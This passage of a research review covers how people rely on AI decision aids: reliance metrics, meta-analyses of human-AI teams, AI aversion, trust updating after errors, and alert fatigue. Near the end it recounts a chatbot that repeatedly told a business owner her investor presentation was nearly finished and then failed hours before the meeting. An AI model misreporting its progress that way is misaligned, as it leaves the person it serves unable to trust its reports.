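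Guo and colleagues use this standard to find out why a person falls short. The radiologist who switches at random on 25 scans scores about 76, almost 8 below the rational 84. Some of the gap arises because she switches on 25 scans instead of 20. The best choice of 25 scans would be all 20 sharp ones and 5 blurred ones, for an expected score of 83.

Her *reliance loss*, the difference between 84 and 83, comes from following the program too much or too little overall. Her *discrimination loss*, the difference between 83 and 76.25, comes from following it on the wrong scans. A warning to follow the program less could gain her about one scan, while learning that its errors are concentrated on blurred images could gain her nearly seven.

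To compare different tasks, Guo and colleagues divide both losses by the most that a rational decision-maker could gain from combining the person's judgment with the program's. Here that is 4 points, the difference between 84 and the 80 she would get by always following the program. They measure losses in points because a switch rate can be far from the ideal while barely lowering the score. If the person and the program were both guessing, for example, every switch rate would give the same expected score.

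Guo and colleagues applied the method to three earlier experiments. In one, Bansal and colleagues had participants answer law school admission questions with help from an AI that was about as accurate as the participants were. Bansal and colleagues suspected that explanations had failed to help because they led people to over-rely on the AI. Guo and colleagues found that participants followed the AI more than a rational decision-maker would have, but that this lowered their performance very little. Most of the loss in performance came from following the AI on the wrong questions.

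In a hotel-review experiment by Lai and Tan, the AI was so much better than the participants that even a rational decision-maker would have gained almost nothing by adding their answers to the AI's. Participants therefore had hardly any chance to outperform the AI, however well they judged its advice. A third experiment, by Fogliato and colleagues, asked people to predict whether defendants would be re-arrested. Those who made their own prediction before seeing the AI's had a smaller reliance loss but a slightly larger discrimination loss, which is further evidence that asking for a first answer changes the behaviour researchers want to measure.

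The estimated discrimination loss depends on how well researchers can estimate what the available information reveals. If every case is unique, as with written reviews, the data contain no similar cases from which to estimate how often each side is right. In their main calculations, Guo and colleagues treat each case's recorded outcome as if a rational person could have predicted it, which sets the standard too high. They report that a more cautious calculation, which groups similar cases, supports the same conclusions.

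The rational decision-maker is also assumed to know how accurate the person and the aid are, which participants often don't know. In the film experiments by Marcoccia and colleagues, for example, a large loss would partly reflect missing information rather than poor reasoning. The method also covers only choices between the person's answer and the aid's, so it doesn't fit estimates, such as a percentage of tumour cells, where people can settle on a number in between.

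### Better than people alone, worse than the better of the two

A simpler test compares people who have an aid with people alone and with the aid alone, and it needs no account of what a rational person would do. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, collected 370 such comparisons from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. They expressed the differences as Hedges' *g*, which is measured in standard deviations.

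On average, people with AI did better than people alone, by 0.64, but worse than either the people or the AI alone, whichever was better, by 0.23. The shortfall was 0.27 in tasks where people chose between set options. In tasks where they created something, such as a text or an image, people with AI outperformed the better of the two alone by 0.19, but this figure comes from only 34 comparisons and was not significantly different from zero.

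The results depended most on whether people or the AI performed better alone. The combination outperformed both by 0.46 when people were better, but did worse than the AI alone by 0.54 when the AI was better. Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with two tasks from one study, in which the interface and the AI's accuracy were the same for both tasks.

| Task | AI alone | People alone | People with AI |
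|---|---|---|---|
| Detecting fake hotel reviews | 73% | 55% | 69% |
| Classifying images of birds | 73% | 81% | 90% |

They suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI. That may be true, but the pattern can arise without it. Suppose the radiologist has a RAIR of 0.4 and an RSR of 0.9. With the original numbers, she gets 78.5 scans right, fewer than the program's 80. If she were instead right on 80 scans alone and the program on 70, the same RAIR and RSR would give her 83.5, more than either gets alone. She is no better at recognising good advice, but her habit of mostly keeping her own answer leads to fewer errors because that answer is more often right.

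The experiments in the 2024 analysis mostly used older kinds of AI. In October 2026 the same researchers published a follow-up restricted to generative AI, which produces text or images. In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) used AI agents to find and screen papers and extract 1,955 results from 420 of them. This set overlapped very little with the earlier one.

| Average difference (95% confidence interval) | 2024 analysis | 2026 analysis |
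|---|---|---|
| People with AI, compared with people alone | 0.64 (0.53 to 0.74) | 0.53 (0.45 to 0.61) |
| People with AI, compared with the better of the two alone | −0.23 (−0.39 to −0.07) | −0.35 (−0.52 to −0.18) |

The main finding therefore still holds with the newer technology. The confidence intervals overlap, so the figures don't show that combinations have become worse. Excluding eight outlying experiments also reduces the new shortfall to 0.20. The estimated gain over people alone may be somewhat too high, because smaller experiments reported larger gains.

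Only 171 of the 1,955 results include a measurement of the AI working alone. So most experiments on generative AI can show that it helps people, but not whether people with AI do better than the AI alone.

In the 2024 analysis, experiments with and without AI explanations had similar results, but in the 2026 analysis, people gained more from AI that explained its answers. Combinations of people and AI also did better when each handled different parts of a task. Vaccaro and colleagues call these comparisons exploratory, since experiments that include explanations or divide the work may differ from the rest in other ways.

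A hospital may have reason to keep its radiologists even if their readings with a program's help are less accurate than the program's own. The experiments measured particular outcomes, such as accuracy on a set of images, but the law may require a radiologist, or she may notice problems that the program was never built to find. If she is there to make the readings more accurate, though, the hospital needs to compare her aided readings with the program's alone, because beating her own unaided score is a much easier test.

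### Right answers, steady skill and an unchanging aid

All of these scores require knowing the right answer for every case. For the hotel reviews, researchers knew which ones paid writers had invented. The right answer for a radiologist's scan is often unknown, because doctors usually order a biopsy only when somebody suspects cancer. If a radiologist overrules the program's alarm and nobody investigates further, the hospital may not learn for years whether she was right.

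The scores also don't account for changes in a person's skill. If a year with the program makes the radiologist worse at reading scans alone, her RAIR and RSR can stay the same while she gets more scans wrong, because neither measure depends on how often her first answer is right. She may also take less care over her first answers once she knows the program's answer always follows. Researchers would then underestimate how well she could read scans without the program.

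Reliance changes as people see an aid succeed and fail. *The Belief Update Gate* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026) cites recent reviews that found no agreed way to measure appropriate reliance over repeated use. Most of the experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed score each decision separately and show little about how a person's reliance develops.

The aid can also change. Suppose the vendor updates the radiologist's program in June, making it better on blurred scans but worse on sharp ones. If she keeps following it mainly on sharp scans, a habit that worked well before the update will now cause errors. A single score for the year would average the two periods and could look acceptable, even though her decisions had become much worse since June.

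## How much of the evidence rests on attitudes and single decisions

Most studies end within a single session, so few researchers have had to assess a radiologist whose skill declines over a year or a program that changes midyear. Many studies also record only what people say about an aid. These weaknesses are separate, since a researcher can repeat a questionnaire every month for a year or record real, paid decisions for only ten minutes. Counts of studies by design in several reviews suggest that the two weaknesses are concentrated in different parts of the literature.

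### What 440 comparisons recorded

The most detailed count comes from research on consumers. *Not all AI is created equal* (Zehnle, Hildebrand and Valenzuela, 2025) combined 440 effect sizes from 172 studies with 76,142 participants. On average, people responded less favourably to AI than to humans, by 0.21 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.14 to 0.29). For each of four realistic features, the table shows how many effects came from studies without it, and the average effect with and without it. Negative values mean aversion to AI.

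| Feature | Effects without it | Average without it | Average with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Field setting | 419 (95.2%) | −0.21 | −0.25 |
| Material richer than text | 397 (90.2%) | −0.20 | −0.26 |
| Real incentives | 388 (88.2%) | −0.22 | −0.16 |
| Behavioural outcome | 373 (84.8%) | −0.23 | −0.14 |

The complaint about attitudes is largely correct for this literature. However, the percentages are shares of effects, not studies, and a single study contributed as many as 24 effects. The percentages are also a poor guide to research on pilots or radiologists, since only 55 of the 440 effects concern healthcare and only 7 concern transport.

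The last row seems to conflict with another of the researchers' figures. When they sorted responses into feelings, judgments and behaviour, they put 131 effects (29.8%) under behaviour, almost twice the 67 (15.2%) they coded as having a behavioural outcome. The larger group probably includes intentions and hypothetical choices, such as how willing a person would be to follow an AI's investment advice, while the smaller one is limited to things people actually did. Even if that explanation is wrong, at least 64 of the 131 "behavioural" responses had no behavioural outcome.

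For many of the effects, we also can't tell whether people were wrong to prefer the human, because that depends on how good the AI was. Zehnle and colleagues coded the AI as equal or superior in 137 effects and as inferior in 28, and recorded no performance level for the other 275. People were averse to AI when they compared it with a human expert (−0.27) but not with a non-expert (0.01). This fits the earlier finding by Logg and colleagues that appreciation depends on whose judgment the algorithm is compared with.

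Average aversion weakened from −0.42 in work published from 2015 to 2019 to −0.12 in work published since 2020. In the newer work, judgments of the AI's competence or performance no longer favoured humans (0.02), but responses coded as behaviour still did (−0.19). A researcher who asked only how competent people think AI is would conclude that aversion had disappeared.

The newest publication in the analysis dates from 2023, so the decline may have gone further since then, or may not continue at the same rate. The analysis compares studies with different people and tasks, so it can't show that any one person became less averse to algorithms as they used them.

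### Does aversion shrink as studies become more realistic?

Zehnle and colleagues suggest that resistance to AI is often an artefact of how researchers study it. They report in their abstract "overall shrinking effect sizes with greater ecological validity", meaning that effects were generally smaller in studies closer to real conditions, and they repeat the claim in the online repository for their data.

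Their separate comparisons give it little support. Aversion was weaker in studies with real incentives and in those with behavioural outcomes, but slightly stronger in field settings and with material richer than text. None of the four differences is statistically significant.

In all four comparisons, the average effect is significantly below zero for the less realistic group but not for the more realistic group. This is mostly a result of group size, although it looks as if the effect shrinks in more realistic studies. The field average of −0.25 is further from zero than the average of −0.21 outside the field. It fails to reach significance only because it rests on 21 effects, which makes its standard error about four times as large.

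In these comparisons, the claim is supported only by two differences in the expected direction, and both could easily be due to chance. A score that combined several features of realism might show a decline that the separate tests miss. The tests also don't prove that realism is unimportant, because the difference between field and other settings could plausibly be anywhere from −0.3 to 0.2. That range includes both a doubling of the average aversion and its disappearance.

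The other large meta-analysis, *AI aversion or appreciation?*, makes the claim harder to accept because it found that people favoured AI more in their attitudes than in their behaviour, whereas Zehnle and colleagues found slightly less aversion in behaviour. Different coding may explain part of the disagreement. The supplement to *AI aversion or appreciation?* classifies every outcome, including stated intentions, as either a behaviour or an attitude, and Zehnle's team may have classified outcomes differently. Until researchers measure attitudes and behaviour in the same people, it is unsafe to assume that realistic studies would find less aversion.

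### Real decisions, mostly in one session

Research on how well people decide with an aid largely avoids relying on attitudes, because it scores decisions against right answers, but it rarely follows people beyond one session. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) recoded the 370 comparisons that Vaccaro and colleagues had collected for their 2024 meta-analysis. It found that 332 of them (90%) came from single-session studies and none came from a field setting.

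The recoding also shows how different these experiments are from the control rooms and cockpits where research on automation bias began. None had participants do several tasks at once, although the 1993 monitoring study found that people missed failures mainly when they had other things to do. Only two of the 370 comparisons used a system that carried out its own solution unless the person vetoed it. In nearly all the others, the system only gave advice, so people had to act to accept it.

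In 114 comparisons, participants made their own decision before seeing the system's, and could then revise it. Measures such as relative AI reliance and relative self-reliance need that first decision, so researchers could calculate them for at most 31% of all the comparisons.

Participants are also rarely the people who would use the aid at work. In 20 of the 22 reliance experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, the participants were lay users or crowd workers (people who do small paid tasks online).

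The largest count comes from *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* (Wang and Baiocchi, 2026), which reviewed 274 randomized trials that compared decisions made with and without an algorithm's help. Only 51 (18.6%) examined whether the effect of the help changed with repeated exposure or persisted after the help stopped. All 274 trials gave at least some people help more than once, so the other 223 could in principle have looked for such changes.

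The 18.6% is a share of only those trials in which each person made at least two decisions. Studies of a single decision cannot examine change, so the share across the whole literature must be lower. The standard for counting a trial was also fairly strict, because the researchers had to have taken explicit steps to measure change. A statistical model that allowed for several decisions by the same person was not enough.

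The review was quick and relied heavily on AI. Elicit, an AI tool for literature reviews, found 5,000 papers published between January 2023 and June 2026 and screened them. Wang checked the data that Elicit had extracted from the 289 papers it kept, and removed 43 papers that did not qualify. She also corrected the coding of repeated exposure for 36 trials, changing 22 from "no" to "yes" and 14 from "yes" to "no". These corrections make the coding more credible, but they could not recover relevant trials that Elicit had wrongly screened out.

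A quarter of the 274 trials took place in real-world settings, compared with about 5% of the effects in the consumer literature. More than half of the trials were in medicine, where researchers often test an aid in the clinic that will use it. But the median trial had 89 people making 28 decisions each, and a radiologist can read that many scans in a morning.

Research on trust often relies on attitudes and single decisions. *Would You Rely on an Eerie Agent?* (2025), a review of whether unsettlingly human-like agents lose people's trust, found that most of the studies it covered, 46 in all, relied on self-report alone. Fike, Wang and Bashir (2026), in *Trust and Calibration in AI-Mediated Decision Support Under Conditions of Risk*, reviewed studies of trust in AI advice, or reliance on it, where decisions involved risk, uncertainty or conflicting information. Of the six studies they selected,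 only one exposed participants to errors that the experimenters controlled, and four did not directly measure whether people's reliance changed. Six studies are too few to represent the field. But trust scores barely predict which people will rely on an aid, so a study that measures only trust cannot show how errors affect decisions.

### Experts doing their usual work

In *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks*, Ziadeh and Knoche (2025) surveyed research on AI that explains its recommendations and tried to work out why some studies found automation bias and others didn't. They found signs that crowd workers and professionals respond differently to advice, so the choice of participants may affect a study's results.

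Five of the studies that found automation bias used workers from Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. These workers judged matters in which they had no stake or expertise, such as whether a criminal would reoffend. Two more studies used people with relevant training, such as medical students, but gave them an unfamiliar task, such as labelling medical articles by topic. Another three tested experts on a task that matched their real work and found much weaker evidence of bias. All four studies that found no automation bias also tested experts on their usual kind of task.

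(The counts do not quite add up. Ziadeh and Knoche report nine studies with automation bias but then describe ten.)

One proposed explanation is that many participants have no reason to check the advice properly. A crowd worker earns more by finishing quickly, while a doctor testing a tool for her own clinic wants to know whether it works. The two studies of trained people doing unfamiliar work fit this explanation, because training in the field was not enough to prevent automation bias.

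But this compares whole studies, which differ in many ways. Most studies that found bias asked people to predict the future, which is harder than judging what the data already show. Experts are also hard to recruit, so a study of experts may be too small to detect a real bias. A tally of studies with and without evidence of bias would then count a weak test as a negative result.

Familiarity with the work does not always protect experts from following wrong advice. In the mammography experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, even very experienced radiologists were wrong more often than right when the system's suggestion was wrong. Results from crowd workers may well exaggerate how often professionals follow wrong advice, but nobody yet knows by how much. Only 12 of the 41 papers that Ziadeh and Knoche examined had tested the experts the system was meant for.

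### Paid behaviour in experimental economics

One body of research relies mainly on people's decisions rather than their stated attitudes. *Human Trust in AI* (Irlenbusch, 2026) surveys experiments from 2020 to 2026 in which people mostly made decisions with real consequences for themselves or others. It includes work from psychology, management and computing if it met the usual standards of experimental economics, such as real incentives and no deception of participants. The researchers typically recorded whether people took an AI's advice, delegated a decision to it, shared data with it or paid for it.

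Some of this work took place in real organisations. Awuah and colleagues studied the screening of teachers in Ghana and found that full automation outperformed human evaluators assisted by an AI, because the evaluators ignored its recommendations and returned to their own idiosyncratic grading. A questionnaire about trust could not have established this. In a recruitment experiment, Avery and colleagues told some candidates that an AI would evaluate them, which raised the share of women who completed their applications by about 30 percentage points relative to men.

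Leaving out incentives is a limitation because they can change the result. Greiner and colleagues found that people relied more on an algorithm's advice when their pay depended on performance than when it was fixed. In the film experiments by Marcoccia and colleagues, paying people for right answers made them request the AI's advice less often. A study without incentives may therefore overstate or understate reliance.

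Irlenbusch chose studies partly because they had incentives, so his survey shows that such evidence exists but not how common it is. Behaviour under incentives also needs interpretation. A job candidate who completes an application because an AI will assess it may just expect a human recruiter to be worse. Applying for a job or sharing data also differs from following a recommendation that may be wrong.

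The rule against deception makes it harder for economists to study how people respond to wrong advice. Dratsch and colleagues presented suggestions they had prepared themselves as the output of a new AI product, which the rule would forbid. An economist has to find an AI that makes real errors or tell participants that the advice can be wrong, as Skitka did in her flight task. People who expect errors may check more carefully than they would at work.

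Paying people does nothing about duration, either. A participant can earn real money for a single choice and never see the algorithm again.

### What one session can establish

One good reason one-shot studies are common is that the experimenter can randomly choose who gets an aid, so the groups differ only by chance at the start. In a hospital, the radiologists who use a program most may be the most curious, the busiest or the least confident, and any of these could affect their accuracy.

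An experimenter can also change one thing and hold everything else constant. In their photograph task, Logg and colleagues changed only the label on the advice, so the label must have caused the difference in how far people moved their estimates. A hospital could hardly do this with its radiologists, because a program and a colleague would give different advice on different scans, with different reasons and at different speeds.

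Such studies also take little of each participant's time. A trial of the median size in Wang and Baiocchi's review yields about 2,500 decisions and takes each participant less than an hour at two minutes per decision. Researchers can therefore test ten versions of a warning and discard nine before any reaches a patient. They can also repeat an experiment, as Marcoccia and colleagues did, finding the same fall in "I don't know" answers several times.

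Longer studies give up some of these advantages. According to *Long-term Measurements* (2026), field studies of how people use AI over time are closer to real life but only observe what happens. Controlled longitudinal studies can identify causes but typically last only a few weeks.

For some questions, researchers should measure a single decision. A patient may decide only once whether to have an operation that a program recommends, and a customer may see an investment chatbot once before choosing a fund.

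Irlenbusch sensibly treats experiments as evidence about mechanisms and the conditions under which they operate, rather than as estimates that hold everywhere. A laboratory study can show that a ready-made answer stops people from searching for their own, but how often this happens in a particular clinic depends on its staff, program and workload.

### What one session cannot separate

Some causes of good and bad decisions take longer than a session to have their effect, and random assignment does nothing to reveal them.

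- **Learning from outcomes.** A radiologist may find out weeks later from a biopsy that she was wrong to overrule the program, and for many scans she never finds out. Experimenters usually either give the right answer immediately, as in the practice rounds of the admissions task, or not at all. Neither shows what people learn from results that arrive late and only for some cases.
- **Habituation.** After thousands of acceptable suggestions, she may open the program's output before the image, or stop reading its explanations. To attribute this to long use, a researcher has to compare her with someone similar who is using the program for the first time.
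- **Fatigue.** A short session leaves out the last hour of a shift, and the effect of many such shifts in a row.
- **Changing skill.** She may get better at reading scans because the program points out signs she used to miss, or worse for lack of practice. Either change is likely to be slow, so researchers need to test her without the program after a long period of use, and compare her with radiologists who never had it.
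- **Response to rare errors.** If a program is wrong on 1% of scans at random, about three-quarters of people who see its advice on 28 scans will never meet an error. A radiologist would need about 1,000 scans to meet ten.

Experimenters get around the last problem by planting errors, but this changes what participants experience. Participants in Skitka's flight task and the hotel-review experiment by Schemmer and colleagues met errors often enough to be reminded repeatedly to check. An experimenter could instead plant one error after a long run of correct advice, but would get only one informative decision from each person, and the run would still be far shorter than months of work.

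Adding more decisions to a session does not by itself solve the problem. By the twenty-eighth scan, a participant is more practiced at the task, more experienced with the program and more tired than at the start. If she follows the program more often by then, any of these could be the reason.

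## How trust and reliance change with repeated use

A radiologist who has used a program for a month has seen some of its suggestions turn out right and others wrong. That experience affects what she expects of the next suggestion, and probably whether she follows it. Researchers can record how trust changes from one decision to the next within a single session. A few studies follow people for days or months, mostly using questionnaires.

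### What one success or failure does to trust

Yang, Schemanske and Searle (2021), in *Toward quantifying trust dynamics*, had 75 people rate their trust in an aid after every decision. Participants looked at 150 pictures and then answered 40 questions about which of two pictures they had seen before. For each one, they gave an answer, saw the aid's recommendation and answered again. They then learned whether their final answer was right, and therefore whether the aid was right, and rated their trust from 0 to 100. The aid was right on 70%, 80% or 90% of questions, depending on the group.

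The table shows the average change in trust after each combination of answers.

| First answer | Final answer | Aid right | Aid wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Wrong | +1.6 | −4.2 |
| Wrong | Right | +1.9 | (almost never happened) |
| Right | Wrong | (almost never happened) | −5.0 |
| Right | Right | +1.2 | −3.7 |

Trust rose a little after correct advice and fell by more after wrong advice. Lee and Moray had found a similar pattern in 1992, when people ran a simulated pasteurisation plant over three days and encountered two pump faults.

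The changes in trust also depended on whether the advice changed the person's answer. Trust fell 5.0 points when wrong advice led someone to abandon a right answer, but 3.7 when the person ignored it. It rose 1.9 points when right advice corrected a mistake and 1.2 when it only confirmed a right answer. Yang and colleagues treat both differences as biases. The first probably is one, because the aid made the same error either way. The second is easier to defend, because if trust is the expectation that an aid will help, advice that corrects a mistake is better evidence of help than advice that changes nothing.

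### A rule for updating trust

A simple rule describes this kind of learning:

new trust = old trust + rate × (outcome − old trust)

The outcome is 100 if the aid was right and 0 if it was wrong. The rate is the share of the gap between trust and outcome that the person closes. Suppose the radiologist's trust starts at 60, and the rate is 0.1 after a success and 0.2 after a failure.

| Step | Program | Calculation | New trust |
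|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Right | 60 + 0.1 × (100 − 60) | 64.0 |
| 2 | Right | 64.0 + 0.1 × (100 − 64.0) | 67.6 |
| 3 | Wrong | 67.6 + 0.2 × (0 − 67.6) | 54.1 |
| 4 | Right | 54.1 + 0.1 × (100 − 54.1) | 58.7 |
| 5 | Right | 58.7 + 0.1 × (100 − 58.7) | 62.8 |

The error in step 3 lowers her trust by more than the two earlier successes raised it. She needs four successes in a row to regain the trust she lost.

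Drops in trust in the picture experiment were about three times as large as gains, which fits the common claim among researchers that trust is easier to lose than to build. But larger drops don't prove a higher rate for failures, where the rate is the fraction of the distance to 0 or 100 that trust moves. At a trust of 70, trust can fall 70 points but rise only 30, so even equal rates produce drops 2.3 times as large as gains. If participants' trust was around 70, their ratings imply a rate only 1.1 to 1.3 times as high for failures as for successes. If their trust was lower, the same ratings would imply a bigger difference between the rates.

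The rule also predicts where trust will settle if the aid's reliability stays constant. If *p* is the share of advice that is right, *a* the rate after successes and *b* the rate after failures, trust will on average approach

100 × *p* × *a* / (*p* × *a* + (1 − *p*) × *b*).

If trust adjusts equally fast after successes and failures, it settles at the percentage of advice that is right. If it adjusts twice as fast after failures, it settles at about 54, 67 and 82 for aids that are right 70%, 80% and 90% of the time. Average trust after the last question was 57, 74 and 82. This suggests that failures carried extra weight, although a rating of 82 on a trust scale need not mean that a person expects 82% of the advice to be right.

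### When the errors come first

Under this rule, old outcomes count for less as new ones arrive, so a program that makes all its errors in the first week should regain most of the radiologist's trust after a long run of successes.

Nourani, King and Ragan (2020), in *The Role of Domain Expertise in User Trust*, tested the effect of the order in which people see right and wrong labels, with 111 people in a session of about 20 minutes. Participants reviewed 40 pictures of insects and similar animals, each with a species label that supposedly came from an image classifier. Nineteen labels were right and 21 were wrong. Some participants saw all the right labels first, and others all the wrong ones. Nobody told them which labels were right, but about half of the participants had taken at least a year of university entomology courses and could spot many of the errors. Everyone rated their trust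 after every five pictures.

The experienced participants who first saw the correct labels began with high trust and lost it when the errors came, as the rule predicts. Afterwards, 21 of the 28 described such a decline.

Among those who saw the errors first, trust rose only slightly and stayed fairly low. With the rates in the worked example, the rule predicts that 19 correct labels in a row would raise trust from almost 0 to about 87. Only 8 of the 27 described an increase, while 11 said they had distrusted the system throughout. One participant noticed that the labels had improved but thought the earlier mistakes were "too scandalous".

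A rate that shrinks with experience would explain part of this. Someone who averaged all the outcomes so far would end at 47.5, whichever order they came in. People may also stop looking closely at an aid once they have decided it is unreliable, and so fail to notice that it has improved. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations. It also measured what people thought of the system, not whether they would have followed it.

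The people who gave up on the classifier had good reason to, because it was wrong more than half the time. But if a good program happens to make many errors in the week a hospital introduces it, the most knowledgeable users could stop using it for much longer than its overall accuracy would justify.

### When nobody learns whether the aid was right

The order of the errors made no significant difference to participants who knew little about insects. They trusted the classifier throughout and overestimated its accuracy, probably because they couldn't recognise its errors.

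The updating rule requires an outcome, so a person who never learns the right answer has to decide for herself whether the advice was correct. If she assumes that unfamiliar advice is right, she counts every suggestion as a success, and her trust climbs towards 100 no matter how bad the aid is.

A user who knows the subject may treat agreement with her own judgment as success, so a program that made exactly the same mistakes as she did would seem perfect to her. For example, a radiologist might be right on 70 of 100 scans and her program on 80, with the two agreeing on 60. If her trust rises and falls at equal rates, it would settle around 60%, well below the program's 80% accuracy. She would count against the program the 25 scans on which it was right and she was wrong, and count in its favor the five on which they made the same mistake.

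Partial feedback can also mislead. Biopsies reveal false alarms much sooner than missed cancers, so the radiologist learns of many of the program's false alarms but very few of the cancers it misses. She could come to distrust its alarms and trust its negative results, whatever the true error rates are. Biswas and colleagues cite work by Lu and Yin in which people with limited feedback used rules of thumb that led to both over-reliance and under-reliance.

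### Feedback that leaves beliefs unchanged

Even when people learn the right answer, they often don't change their rating of the aid. Biswas and colleagues reanalysed an experiment in which 240 people did 30 trials each, ten on grammar, ten on travel planning and ten on questions about images. On each trial, participants saw an AI's answer, decided whether to use it and learned whether it was right. Then they estimated, from 0 to 100, how likely the AI was to be right in future.

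People didn't change their estimate after 67.3% of trials. On average, they moved it about half as far as they should have under Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in light of evidence. When they did change it, they moved it about 95% as far as the formula required.

This could mean that people ignore most feedback but learn almost perfectly from the rest, although removing all the zeros from an average is bound to raise it. A person who thinks in round numbers may also change her mind slightly several times before she moves the slider from 70 to 80. The paper's subtitle refers to separating "inertia from learning", but Biswas and colleagues acknowledge that they can't tell from their data whether a belief stayed the same or changed slightly without being reported.

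Among estimates that changed, feedback had an effect equivalent to an updating rate of about 0.19. If a third of estimates change at that rate and the rest don't change, the average rate is roughly 0.06, close to what the picture experiment implies. A smooth curve can therefore describe a group even when hardly anyone in it adjusts a little each time.

The data also provide better evidence that people give more weight to an AI's failures than to its successes. With the distance between belief and outcome held constant, a failure was somewhat more likely to change an estimate, although coarse use of the scale could also produce this difference.

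Feedback improved calibration for many people. At the start of a task, participants' estimates of the AI's accuracy were off by about 30 points. By the end, the error had fallen to 21 points for people who changed their estimate at least once during the experiment. It was still 30 for those who never did, even though the feedback they saw was just as surprising.

### Ignoring frequent alerts

Some aids interrupt people many times a day, and clinicians who get a lot of alerts dismiss most of them, which researchers call *alert fatigue*. Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017), in *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, distinguish two possible causes. One is overload, where a person facing many alerts at once can't sort the useful from the useless. The other is desensitisation, which, unlike overload, requires that a person respond less and less to the same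 alert as it becomes familiar.

One study examined three and a half years of records from 112 primary care clinicians in and around New York, who had received almost 1.3 million reminders about recommended care, such as vaccinations and cancer screening. Clinicians were 30% less likely to accept a reminder for each additional reminder they received per visit, and 10% less likely for each five-percentage-point increase in the share of reminders that repeated an earlier one for the same patient. The number of patients they saw made no detectable difference.

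These results are consistent with overload. The researchers tested for desensitisation by following six newly launched reminders. Acceptance fell after an early peak for only one, a flu vaccination reminder. They suspect it fell because patients who came late in the season had already been vaccinated elsewhere.

That is a weak test, because six reminders are few and the clinicians were already receiving a median of more than 4,000 a year. They may have become numb to reminders long before the new ones appeared. Ancker and colleagues also cite a study by Embi and Leonard in which clinicians' response rate to alerts about recruiting patients for a clinical trial did fall, from about 50% to about 35% over 36 weeks.

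Clinicians dismissed 88% of a reminder's repeats for the same patient if they had dismissed it the first time, compared with 52% if they had accepted it. This may reflect habit, or the original reason for dismissing the reminder may still have applied, as when a patient refuses a vaccine in March and again in May. The records don't show which dismissals were mistakes.

Clinicians may also dismiss an alert because it comes at a bad time. In *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals*, staff described quickly dismissing alerts that appeared when they had opened a patient's chart for another purpose. *Wearable Electronic Monitoring of Vital Signs in Hospitalised Adults*, a review of patient monitoring, found mostly negative effects in 30 of 48 studies of alerts, and in some cases staff had deliberately disabled alarms. A nurse who disables an alarm may still believe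 that the monitor measures heart rate accurately, so staff can stop relying on alerts without losing trust in the measurements.

### Days and months with the same aid

*Open Questions Towards Skill-Sustaining Reliance in Reflective AI Engagement* (de Jong, 2026) summarises studies of trust by Kahr and colleagues. In repeated legal decision tasks, trust changed with the AI's accuracy, the type of explanation and the timing of errors. In a field study, logistics professionals came to trust an AI planning system over time even though they recognised its flaws. Their trust depended on the system's transparency and consistency as well as its performance. A rule that only counts right and wrong answers doesn't easily explain this, since a planner may value a system whose errors she can predict. But growing trust doesn't show that the professionals relied on the system when they should have.

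*Evolution of Programmers' Trust in Generative AI Programming Assistants* (Shah, Porter and colleagues, 2025) measured only attitudes. The researchers surveyed 71 computer science students before and after an 80-minute lecture on GitHub Copilot, an AI tool that writes and explains code. The lecture included a short exercise with the tool. The students then used Copilot for ten days to add a feature to a large existing program and answered the survey again.

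| Students' own report | Trust rose | No change | Trust fell |
|---|---|---|---|
| After the lecture and first use | 49.3% | 33.8% | 16.9% |
| After the ten-day project | 39.4% | 23.9% | 36.6% |

Falls in trust became much more common after extended use, but slightly more students' trust rose (28) than fell (26). Average agreement with "Overall, I trust GitHub Copilot" changed little, from 2.96 out of 5 before the lecture to 3.08 after it and 3.15 after the project. Among students whose trust rose during the project, 57% mentioned correct code, while 54% of those whose trust fell mentioned incorrect code.

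After the project, more than a third of all the students said that Copilot needs a competent programmer to do or correct part of the work. That may be a more useful lesson than a change in overall trust, because it helps them judge when to check the code. Shah and colleagues did not record whether the students accepted good code and rejected bad code, so it is unknown whether they acted on this lesson. The lecture taught students how the tool works and demonstrated its errors, so the first set of changes doesn't come from use alone.

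Hümmer, Durner and colleagues (2026), in *AI, Metacognition, and the Verification Bottleneck*, surveyed students and staff at a German university in three waves over six months. The share of respondents who used AI daily rose from 52.4% to 95.7%. But the waves had only 21, 36 and 23 participants, and people joined and left between them, so some of the rise could come from changes in who chose to answer.

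Most of the survey was self-reported, but it also included four math problems with right answers. Accuracy was 95.2% on the easiest problem and 47.8% on the hardest. This is a difference between problems, not a decline over six months. The survey also had no comparison group that didn't use AI, so the results can't show that AI caused the errors.

### Continuing to use an aid that makes mistakes

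All of these accounts assume that errors reduce trust and that lower trust reduces use. Beacock, Xu and colleagues (2026) challenge the second assumption in *AI usage patterns are shaped by perceived gains in human agency*. They used video diaries, long interviews and visits to homes and offices to study 51 people in the United States, Germany and Singapore, most of whom used AI chatbots daily. Many participants felt that AI had increased their *agency*, or ability to act and shape their own lives, and kept using it after serious errors.

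One business owner asked a chatbot to prepare a presentation for investors. It repeatedly told her the work was nearly finished, then failed ten hours before the meeting. She made the presentation herself and kept using the chatbot, which she believed had helped her in much more important ways. A medical student who had received a made-up figure in investment advice said, "Trust can't be broken because I never had it in the first place."

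In a Google-funded study, Beacock and colleagues conclude that the usual models of trust may no longer explain how people use conversational AI, but their evidence supports a narrower conclusion. The main participants were all current daily users, so the study leaves out anyone who had already quit because of errors. It also relies heavily on people's own explanations of why they kept using it.

Much of the conflict also depends on what "trust" means. In Lee and See's sense, the business owner still trusted the chatbot, because she evidently expected it to help her. But she wasn't confident that any particular answer would be right. A version of the updating rule could fit her case if it were based on how useful the chatbot had been instead of whether it was correct, because one failed presentation would then reduce her trust only slightly after months of help.

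Continued use doesn't amount to over-reliance either, since a person can consult a chatbot every day and check every important answer. But the interviews show that researchers can't predict from error counts alone whether people will keep using an aid, especially when the errors do little harm and the help feels valuable.

### Relying well and keeping one's own skill

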